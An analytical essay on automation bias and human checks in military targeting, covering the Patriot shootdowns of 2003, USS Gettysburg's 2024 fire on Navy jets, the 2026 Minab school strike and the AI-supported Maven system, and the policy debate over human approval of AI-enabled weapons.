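In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's main task was to stop ballistic missiles. Its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises a British board of inquiry, describes how one crew fired at a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Their radar screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an identification query, received no reply and launched a missile, killing both airmen aboard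 the Tornado.

Patriot's software had compared the Tornado's path with criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the aircraft met those criteria as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The software also treated the lack of a reply as a sign of a missile, so when the crew looked to the failed query for confirmation, they were partly counting the same evidence twice. The most likely cause of the missing reply was a power failure in the Tornado's transponder, which may have given no warning in the cockpit. The battery could not try the second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft were using, because it had not loaded the codes. Its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a radio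 relay with a neighbouring battery.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, says three minutes passed between the Tornado's classification as a missile and its destruction, but that could include other steps and the interceptor's flight. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. For the crew, though, waiting meant risking their lives on the chance that the software was wrong, and their army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the software.

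The British board named eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the training, the battery's isolation, the rules of engagement and the transponder. US Central Command emphasised the transponder and, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story, found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it also faulted the rules themselves.

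### The F/A-18, 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had Patriot batteries keep their launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look before each engagement. Hawley, the army psychologist, explains that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, meaning only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on a nearby Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

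Over-trust explains why the director took the false track seriously enough to prepare for a shot. It doesn't explain the shot itself, because he had not decided to fire. Either he did not know which mode the batteries were in or he forgot under pressure. The standby order was a sign of distrust. It was meant to add a form of approval control, but the signal for approval was the same as a routine order to get ready.

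An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the interceptor in flight, saying he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley called this hindsight. Hawley doesn't say how much time the director had, so it is hard to judge who was right.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for it. No more missiles came and Patriot did not fire again during the invasion, so it is unknown whether the restriction would have let a missile through.

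### Trusting the system without question

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the Patriot crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He asked Hawley's laboratory to find out how the crews had come to rely on the system so heavily.

Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) traces the problem to well before the war. A series of operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully correct the fault and operator training did not cover it. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army put inexperienced people in key control posts. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army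 describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had deteriorated.

Hawley calls the result automation bias, but he warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what the Army had trained them to do. There is a strong case for excusing the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. They accepted a wrong classification, but they had little independent evidence against it and nobody had taught them that this kind of error was likely. People cannot judge how much to rely on a system if its known faults are kept from them.

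The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, put less weight on trust. Its first complaint was that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The second was that Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The third concerned Patriot's own design. Its procedure was largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software.

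The board thought that such a procedure would be needed against heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, there were nine ballistic missiles to pick out among 41,000 friendly flights. If transponders had failed on just 1% of those flights, about 45 friendly flights would have sent no transponder signal for every missile, so a missing signal would have been poor evidence of an enemy. The board recommended more operator control and repairs to the identification system.

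### Did Navy practice protect Aegis crews?

Kahn and colleagues compare how the Army managed Patriot with how the Navy managed Aegis, a similar technology. The Army's guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy preferred human decisions. Several qualified sailors help identify a track on an Aegis ship, and they can do it by hand even in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual also warns that identification equipment may be faulty.

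This difference in attitude is real, but it matters less when there is no time. Under the same manual, crews must assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and they cannot get the correct reply. A sceptical sailor who followed that rule would have treated the silent Tornado much as the Patriot crew did.

Adding people does not guarantee more checks, either. On Vincennes, three others supported the operator who reported a descent, but Fogarty's inquiry could not establish that they had reached that view independently. They were all listening to crowded voice circuits, and the captain's adviser may have taken one repeated mistake for four separate readings.

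Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Patriot and Aegis approaches both carry risks. The evidence supports little more than that, because the crews do different jobs in different surroundings and nobody has counted how many correct decisions each approach produced. In December 2024, a month after the comparison was published, an Aegis crew fired at two of the Navy's own jets.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

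In the early hours of 22 December 2024, two F/A-18 Super Hornets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. American aircraft had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen hours earlier, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, which directed air defence for the carrier's group, mistook both jets for cruise missiles and fired at them. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the investigation the Navy released in December 2025, the first crew watched a missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second jet's pilot switched on his afterburners, and a missile passed one or two plane lengths behind.

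It is unclear from the published account whether software or a person first labelled the jets as missiles. Only a software label would be comparable to the wrong recommendations used in experiments on automation bias. The crew had little to check the label with. The ship's identification system had intermittent faults, including out-of-date readings and replies that did not match the shared radar picture, and the sailors on watch did not know it wasn't working. If they took the lack of a friendly reply as a sign of a missile, they were trusting equipment that could not have correctly identified the jets.

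Other sources of information were failing too. Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days and hours. The cruiser had restricted its main radar while its helicopter landed, and restored full coverage only shortly before the engagements. A radar aircraft overhead also had radar trouble. The Navy later found that the identification fault affected ships across the fleet, and has spent more than $55 million fixing deficiencies in Aegis.

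Gettysburg's crew also knew too little about what their own side was doing. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and took no part in planning that night's strike. The carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information. Investigators found that the cruiser's crew lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague is making a mistake. Some people called for a cease-fire, but others ignored them or did not hear. The second jet came in to land about a minute after the first jet's approach, and Gettysburg fired again.

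Investigators blamed the captain. They found that he had lost his grasp of the situation, that his team could not help him regain it, and that his decision was "neither responsible nor prudent". They also wrote that action at several levels could have prevented it. The War Zone gives no figure for how long he had to decide.

That is a much harsher verdict than Rogers received, partly because the investigators used a different standard. Fogarty asked whether Rogers had acted prudently on what his crew told him. The Gettysburg investigators judged the captain against all the information available to him, including the equipment faults he could have understood and allowed for. By that standard Rogers might have been judged more harshly, since consoles a few feet away showed the airliner's true altitude. The blame an inquiry assigns is therefore weak evidence about whether trust in automation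 caused an accident.

### More trust or less?

This table compares the four shootdowns. A dash marks a time that the published accounts used here do not give.

| | Time to decide | Source of the mistake | Would relying on the system's data have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vincennes | 3 min 40 s | A stray military reply and a false report of descent | Possibly |
| Patriot, Tornado | About 1 min | Software classified an aircraft as a missile | No |
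| Patriot, F/A-18 | – | Interference created a false track, and an order to prepare caused a launch | No |
| Gettysburg | – | Faulty identification and data links, and poor coordination | Unclear |

Telling every crew to trust automation less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped Flight 655. It is more useful to distinguish what a system measures from what it infers. The Vincennes crew neglected the aircraft's altitude, which radar measures well, while the crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a classification, which was a guess based on broad criteria. Measurements can also be wrong, as in the F/A-18 case, where the false track began with the radar itself.

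The crews' expectations contributed to these mistakes, as did their trust in automation. Rogers's crew had been warned about F-14s, Patriot crews were watching for missiles, and Gettysburg's crew was under attack by cruise missiles. Each crew saw the threat it was prepared for. Such expectations are often sensible. A year before the Vincennes incident, an Iraqi jet struck the frigate USS Stark, and American commanders then received clearer authority to fire first.

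Broken communication links also kept information from the firing crews. The Tornado's base was expecting it home, and the carrier was preparing to land the jets that Gettysburg fired at. Crews with the right attitude to automation would still have needed this information.

These accidents can show how trust in automation goes wrong, but not how often. Hawley calculates that 18% of American Patriot engagements in Iraq, two out of 11, hit friendly aircraft. In the other nine, crews with the same training relied on the same system to engage real missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. No accident inquiry examined why those crews trusted the system. The 18% also excludes the times a crew correctly held fire, whether because they believed the system or because they doubted it.

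Accidents caused by too little trust may be even harder to find. If a crew dismisses a correct warning and the missile misses, there may be nothing to investigate. Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in later tests of Patriot's software, especially when events did not follow the script. Such tests are a better place to measure over-trust, because evaluators know what every track really was.

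## What did the 2026 Minab school strike show about AI-supported targeting?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 157 people, most of them children, according to Airwars (2026), a London-based group that tracks civilian deaths. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry held US forces responsible and called the strike a targeting mistake. Unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, which had about a minute to doubt a wrong label, the US military had roughly ten years to notice that a building on a naval base had become a school.

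The staff planning the campaign used an AI-supported system called Maven. The evidence so far points more clearly to a neglected database and checks that nobody made than to the excessive trust in Maven that critics soon suspected.

### What Maven does

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. Palantir, an American data company, has since turned it into a much broader planning tool, the Maven Smart System. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. When a user selects a target, the software suggests which unit should strike it, with which munitions and from which direction. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders used to consult eight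 or nine separate systems for this.

Maven can also suggest targets and help rank them. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. Pentagon officials stress that human commanders decide on every strike, so on paper Maven works under approval control.

Accounts differ on what Claude, Anthropic's large language model, contributed. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents for Maven. The New York Times reported that it does not directly create targets but helps to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. Klare gives it a larger role, writing that the combined system can list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, rank them by strategic importance, and produce new lists within minutes of reading the damage reports. The Decoder's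 *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

An officer still has to investigate a point of interest, whereas a ranked list of targets is close to a recommendation to strike. No public evidence shows that Claude processed anything about the school. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the model to select targets in Iran. By May the US military had barred Anthropic from serving it because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The military had recruited OpenAI and others instead.

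### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The figure of 1,000 for the first day refers to targets the software suggested, not targets American forces hit.

Most of the time pressure came from this volume. The base at Minab could not move, and Albergotti's sources believe it was a "deliberate target", one that planners choose in advance. It had probably been on a list that the military built over decades and its lawyers examined. Reviewers would normally have checked it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

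The volume of targets probably doesn't explain why a short check was missed. Four hours of analysis for each of 13,000 targets would take 52,000 hours, or full-time work for about 170 analysts over 38 days of eight-hour shifts. That might have been too much for the two intelligence agencies that help to develop targets, which have "dozens, even hundreds" of analysts at the military's regional commands, according to The New York Times. But 15 minutes for each target, enough to compare a building with a recent photograph, would need only about 11 analysts.

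The calculation overstates the time analysts had to review each target, because they had other work and the war's first days were the busiest. However, planners had had the longest to prepare the first day's targets. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that planners added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the last weeks before the attack, and it is unclear whether the school was one of them. If it was, reviewers still had a long time to examine the building, though weeks instead of years.

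### How a school stayed on the list

The building had belonged to a base of the naval branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that a fence went up between the building and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, and it gained three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

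In 2019 an American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the tool had no link to MIDB, the official database the military uses to develop targets. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Other staff reviewed the building several times after 2019, but none of them updated the entry.

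The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, therefore sent Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, data with a code marking the building as a military target. Officers there used that data to draw up the strike coordinates.

The Decoder cites a report that the imagery behind the "outdated intelligence" was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, when the play area had already been visible for two years. If so, even the old photographs showed signs of a school, and the label was more out of date than they were.

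Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 on the morning of the strike, and the school's staff phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. Some children were still waiting when the missiles arrived. The missiles hit at least five buildings in the compound, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175. Airwars identified 157 people, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total at between 157 and 168. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156. Iranian state media soon settled on 168, while other Iranian officials gave at least 175. The Airwars minimum is the best documented because it counts only people who were individually identified.

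### People, old data or AI?

In one of the first detailed reports, 11 days after the strike, officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data programs were at fault, but that human error was more likely. The newspaper compared Minab with the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, when the CIA misidentified the building using old maps and military planners assumed the agency had verified it. That bombing killed three people and involved no AI.

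Albergotti went further and argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school. He is probably right about the search, but the military already had Maven and the school was still hit. What people asked the software to look for therefore matters more than what it could have found.

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. In 2015, a strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people. In 2021, a strike on people the military had misidentified killed 10. The 2015 strike happened before Project Maven existed, so the military was already making such errors without AI and can still make them when it uses AI.

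In September, Bloomberg published an account from officials familiar with the Pentagon's unreleased investigation. According to Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), the officials described a chain of failures that included compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, as well as the old intelligence and the wrong classification. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

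Staff cuts may also have contributed. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the strike followed naturally from the Trump administration's cuts to the staff who work on limiting civilian harm. Wes Bryant, who worked in the affected office, said the cuts stopped its work on updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. He also said it was well known when he worked there that the lists were out of date. The problem therefore predated the cuts, but the cuts may have prevented someone from fixing it in time.

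These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the March reports mostly explain where the wrong label came from, while the September account also covers why reviewers didn't catch it. Maven could have recommended the site because the database listed it as a naval facility. The remaining disagreement is over whether reviewers would have checked the target more carefully if it had reached them without the software.

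Anonymous officials supplied most of the evidence on both sides, and some may have had reasons to prefer one version. Blaming an analyst's unread note protects a software programme that the Pentagon is expanding, while blaming the software protects the officers who approved the strike. Bloomberg's sources spoke after investigators had had months to work, which is a reason to give their account more weight. However, "heavy reliance" does not amount to a finding of over-reliance, because a staff that uses one system for nearly everything relies on it heavily even if it checks every result.

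### Was it automation bias?

Approving the school as a target counts as automation bias under Jovchevski and colleagues' standard only if someone had the time, the duty and the information to check the target.

The military had time to check its targets, at least before the war, and a duty to do so, although it had divided that duty among many people. Officers at Central Command are responsible for checking what the intelligence agencies send them, and intelligence officers are supposed to update old target data from newer imagery. A more formal check of the underlying intelligence, called target vetting, is optional. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for strikes on a campaign's first day would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command vetted the targets.

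Information is the hardest of the three to judge. The reviewers could not access the 2019 note. The play area was visible on Google Earth, and the school appeared in Iranian business listings, but a reviewer would have needed a reason to look. Albergotti's sources thought that a reviewer who had the old label and no earlier photographs for comparison had little reason for doubt.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarizes a July CNN report in which three sources said the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. The sources said that senior officials ignored these alerts for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike.

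If that is right, the strike was not a simple case of automation bias, because people overrode a correct warning from the software. They may still have trusted the bad recommendation that the warning was attached to.

An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets have old records, each of which triggers an alert, and three of those 600 buildings have become civilian. A commander who dismisses every alert will be right 597 times out of 600. But checking all 600, at 15 minutes each, would take 150 hours, or one day's work for 19 analysts, which is worth doing to spare three civilian buildings. With real numbers the check might take more work, but it would have to take vastly more before ignoring the alerts became reasonable.

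The strike also lacks the comparison that experiments use to detect automation bias. Nobody knows how often similar staff, working from the same database without Maven, would have approved the school. The earlier disaster in Belgrade shows that they could have, but one case isn't enough to estimate a rate. Nobody knows how many of the 13,000 targets were wrongly chosen, either.

Faster targeting could have killed more civilians even if nobody trusted the software too much. If one target in 1,000 is a mistake, a campaign against 1,300 targets makes one or two mistakes and one against 13,000 makes 13. Albergotti, who mostly defends the technology, also raises this danger. In Klare's article, Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House worries that approval could become "a mere formality". That may have happened at Minab, but the public evidence for a failure to verify is much stronger than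 the evidence that trust in AI caused that failure.

### The UN mission's finding

In September, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime in the strike by launching an indiscriminate attack (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and concluded that the United States had acted recklessly.

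Anzalone writes that the mission found the school building "intentionally targeted", meaning that the building was the intended target and was not hit by a stray missile meant for the base. The mission did not find that the people who chose the building knew it was a school, but it faulted them for not verifying what it was.

"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission worked without American cooperation. According to Shalev, it wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. The same report also accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026), so it is hard to dismiss as Iranian propaganda.

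Recklessness usually means seeing a risk and taking it anyway. A commander who dismissed repeated alerts about old data would fit that description, but an analyst who sincerely believed the information on a screen would fit it less well. The CNN reporting therefore matters to the legal question as well as the psychological one.

### More AI, to check the targets

Central Command has responded partly by using more AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is in military or civilian use. The command also added more publicly available information and tightened procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

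Public information is probably the most valuable addition, because it does not come from the database that was wrong. Targeting experts interviewed by the Los Angeles Times had suggested something similar, with software automatically comparing target data with services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. But Maven still cannot correct the official database, so a wrong entry it detects can reappear in the next plan unless somebody changes it by hand.

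The effect on the reviewers is harder to predict. Suppose ten buildings on a long target list have become civilian, and people working alone would catch half of them.

| | Civilian buildings missed |
| --- | --- |
| People check alone and catch half | 5 |
| AI catches nine, and people catch half of the rest | 0.5 |
| AI catches nine, and people stop checking | 1 |
| AI catches three, and people catch a tenth of the rest | 6.3 |

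With these invented figures, a good AI check helps even if it makes people less careful. A poor one, such as one that relies on the same old records, can do harm if people take the absence of a flag as proof that the building is military. That would be an omission error, like those Skitka's students made when their aid gave no alert. Central Command has published no catch rates, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest to reality.

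If the July reports are correct, better flags would not have helped, because the earlier system already had warnings and senior officials ignored them. The tightened procedures may matter more than the software if they make it harder to skip a check.

### An unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted findings in April. Central Command was still reviewing them in July. After the 2021 strike in Kabul, by comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

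The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays CNN reporting that military leaders had not ordered the full intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. One source said the review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when such a review contradicted President Trump's claims about damage to Iran's nuclear programme. Central Command also restricted the investigators' interviews to a few officers, so commanders who were still launching strikes could not learn from the interviews.

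In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections (*Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026). The report was still unpublished on 23 October, when David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said he believed a human had made the final decision.

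The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, testified in May only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Petraeus is very likely right that a person approved the strike, since the rules require it, but that approval is little evidence of whether automation bias played a part. The inquiry's records could show what that person saw, whether anyone compared the label with a recent photograph, and who decided that the alerts could wait.

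## What makes a human check work when there is little time?

A person almost certainly approved the strike on the school in Minab. In September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The hearing notice lists five witnesses from human rights groups, policy institutes and a university (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026).

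### The argument over approval

Approval adds little if the person giving it has neither time nor separate evidence. An operator who has 11 seconds and sees only a "hostile" label and a button has no information beyond what the software has already used. Pressing the button shows only that the operator was alert, and it allows an inquiry to blame the operator if the label was wrong.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds the legal objection that the laws of war require qualitative judgements, which a probability cannot replace. If states treat probabilities from an AI system as legal assessments, the protection of civilians may gradually weaken even if a person still signs every order.

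Eric Wesley, a retired US Army general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, accept part of the criticism in *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), where they describe an exhausted operator under fire whose click may "become a ritual". They want commanders to set limits beforehand and let the machine act within them, rather than rely on a better last-second check, because a machine may make fewer mistakes than a frightened person.

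Wesley and Poynton's main evidence is that a US tank gunner could count as ready for battle after correctly identifying 80% of the vehicles on a set of flash cards, while experimental algorithms have reached about 98.8% on recognition tasks. This comparison favours the machine too much, because the 80% is the minimum for passing, not an average, and nothing indicates that the gunners and algorithms saw the same images. A gunner in battle may also know where friendly units are. Wesley and Poynton also point out that driverless taxis have had fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, but taxis don't face opponents who use disguises to fool them.

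Their argument about speed is stronger. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told senators that AI gives an advantage in "targeting cycles" (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). In missile defence, the advantage is easy to calculate. Suppose ten missiles approach a ship together, one operator has 45 seconds to decide, and a proper check takes 9 seconds. The operator has time to check and approve shots at five missiles, and the other five reach the ship unopposed. The operator could instead approve shots at all ten at once, but would then be checking only that an attack is under way, not that every track is a missile.

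### How much a check has to catch

Suppose an aid is wrong in 5% of cases and the crew catches 40% of its errors. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong. The crew stops 20 of them and acts on the other 30.

The crew will also reject some good recommendations. If they reject 2% of the 950 good ones, the check causes 19 mistakes, almost as many as the 20 it prevents. The last column of this table shows how much good advice a crew can reject before the check causes more mistakes than it prevents.

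| Aid is wrong | Crew catches | Wrong recommendations followed, per 1,000 | Good advice the crew can reject before the check does net harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | None | 50 | None |
| 5% | 40% | 30 | 2.1% |
| 5% | 80% | 10 | 4.2% |
| 1% | 40% | 6 | 0.4% |

When the aid is wrong only 1% of the time, the crew has to be very good at telling its errors from its good advice. An operator who overrules it on a vague suspicion will probably do more harm than good.

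The last column treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but they seldom are. Suppose an aid is wrong 5% of the time, every wrong recommendation is to shoot a friendly aircraft, and doing so is ten times as bad as wrongly holding fire. A crew that catches 40% of the aid's errors could then reject up to 21% of its good advice before the check did net harm. Whether to keep approval control therefore depends on the consequences of the errors as well as their number. This favors strict checks on a strike list, where rejecting a good target usually delays the strike by a day, and much lighter ones when a missile is about to hit the ship.

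### What the rules require

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that "appropriate" is a flexible term. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, and it provides for autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without that approval. A Pentagon official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the directive keeps a human operator in the loop, which overstates what it requires.

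The Department of Defense also requires the controls to make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and to give "transparent feedback on system status". A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input from the operator.

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software such as Maven, which proposes targets to people. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the rules should treat software that selects targets as a weapon system itself. The failures at Minab support this view, since they came long before anyone launched a missile.

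The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that he was concerned a rapid revision could reduce testing or operators' ability to exercise judgement. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted in early September that the 90 days were about to run out. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since then, so the January 2023 text still seems to apply.

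Congress has considered putting parts of the directive into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft that would require a way for people to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each target, and collect reports of failures and near misses. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and in the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would pass.

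The records could be the most useful part, because a register of near misses would include errors that crews caught, which accident inquiries leave out. However, the Senate draft would put the Pentagon's testing office in charge of checking these systems, and Liang reports that the office faced a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

A critic quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) warned that the Senate's draft rules might preserve the appearance of human control while actual control eroded. The concern is reasonable because a system could let a person supervise and intervene, as the rules require, without giving that person enough time or evidence to do either well.

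International texts are similarly general. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, does call on states to reduce the risk of automation bias by training the people who use or approve military AI, but it is not legally binding.

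At UN talks on autonomous weapons in March 2026, several states wanted a binding requirement for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that the United States again resisted fixed thresholds, for the practical reason that a threshold that suits a strike on a building could make a ship's defences useless. But if the standard has no threshold, a crew cannot use it to judge when 11 seconds is too short.

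### Showing evidence, doubt and alternatives

Designers can leave out the recommendation and show only the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that automation bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of supporting the person's own analysis. They also describe a 1992 flight simulation by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them shut it down, compared with a quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist.

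The Tomahawk and sensor-to-shooter experiments suggest the same thing, but neither compared shorter and longer deadlines. Leaving out the recommendation also slows decisions. Students in the Tomahawk experiment decided much faster with the algorithm's ranking. Leaving it out is hardly an option when assigning weapons, because nobody can work out the best pairing of 20 weapons and 10 threats by hand in 45 seconds.

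It is better to withhold the software's answer during identification. The software could still pair weapons with threats, but the display would show the operator an object's height, speed, heading and radio replies without the word "hostile". Some of this information takes no extra time to check. If the large display on Vincennes had shown the airliner's altitude, as the inquiry later suggested, the captain could have read it faster than he could hear it reported.

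A display can also show the software's confidence level and its second-choice recommendation. In the earlier example, small changes in one aircraft's identification changed the recommendation. A line reading "depends on the identity of track 2" might take two seconds to read, and the operator would then know what to check in the remaining nine seconds.

The review cited by Jovchevski and colleagues found more automation bias when people aren't told the aid's confidence in each case. The closest test under a deadline is by Tatasciore and Loft. Seeing more of the aid's reasoning helped their participants but did not make up for the lost time.

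The confidence figure must be accurate, because a high number beside a wrong label will make the crew less likely to check the label. Showing uncertainty helps only with errors that have a low confidence figure, so errors with a high one need another remedy.

### Answering first, and thinking again

Operators can also make their own judgement before they see the advice. In Swaroop and colleagues' timed puzzles about alien medicine, this made people less likely to agree with bad recommendations and did not lower their overall scores. In one of the luggage-screening experiments, results were also better when people searched the image before seeing the advice. Timed experiments therefore support this remedy better than most of the others, although the alien puzzles allowed about a minute each.

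People who commit to an answer may then stick to it. Participants in the face-matching experiment answered before they saw the aid's answer, and they would have done better by accepting all of the aid's answers. When the aid is accurate and the operator is often wrong, answering first could cause more errors than it prevents.

If each first answer takes five seconds, answers for four missiles take 20 of the 45 seconds. Some of that time may overlap with the 15 seconds of tracking and processing. An operator who can already see the object on the display could use those 15 seconds to form a first view, at least of where it came from and whether it is climbing.

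Jovchevski and colleagues suggest two tools that deliberately interrupt the operator. "Reflection machines" prompt people to reconsider a decision, and "defeaters" present information that undercuts the recommendation. For Flight 655, a defeater might have been a message that the "F-14" was still climbing. Both are proposals without evidence from decisions made in seconds.

People learn to dismiss a prompt that is usually unnecessary, and the experience with driver-assistance software is discouraging. Kahn and colleagues describe a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 in which the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that added more alerts and controls, and within about four months the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into that update. At Minab, according to CNN's sources, senior officers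 ignored alerts about old intelligence.

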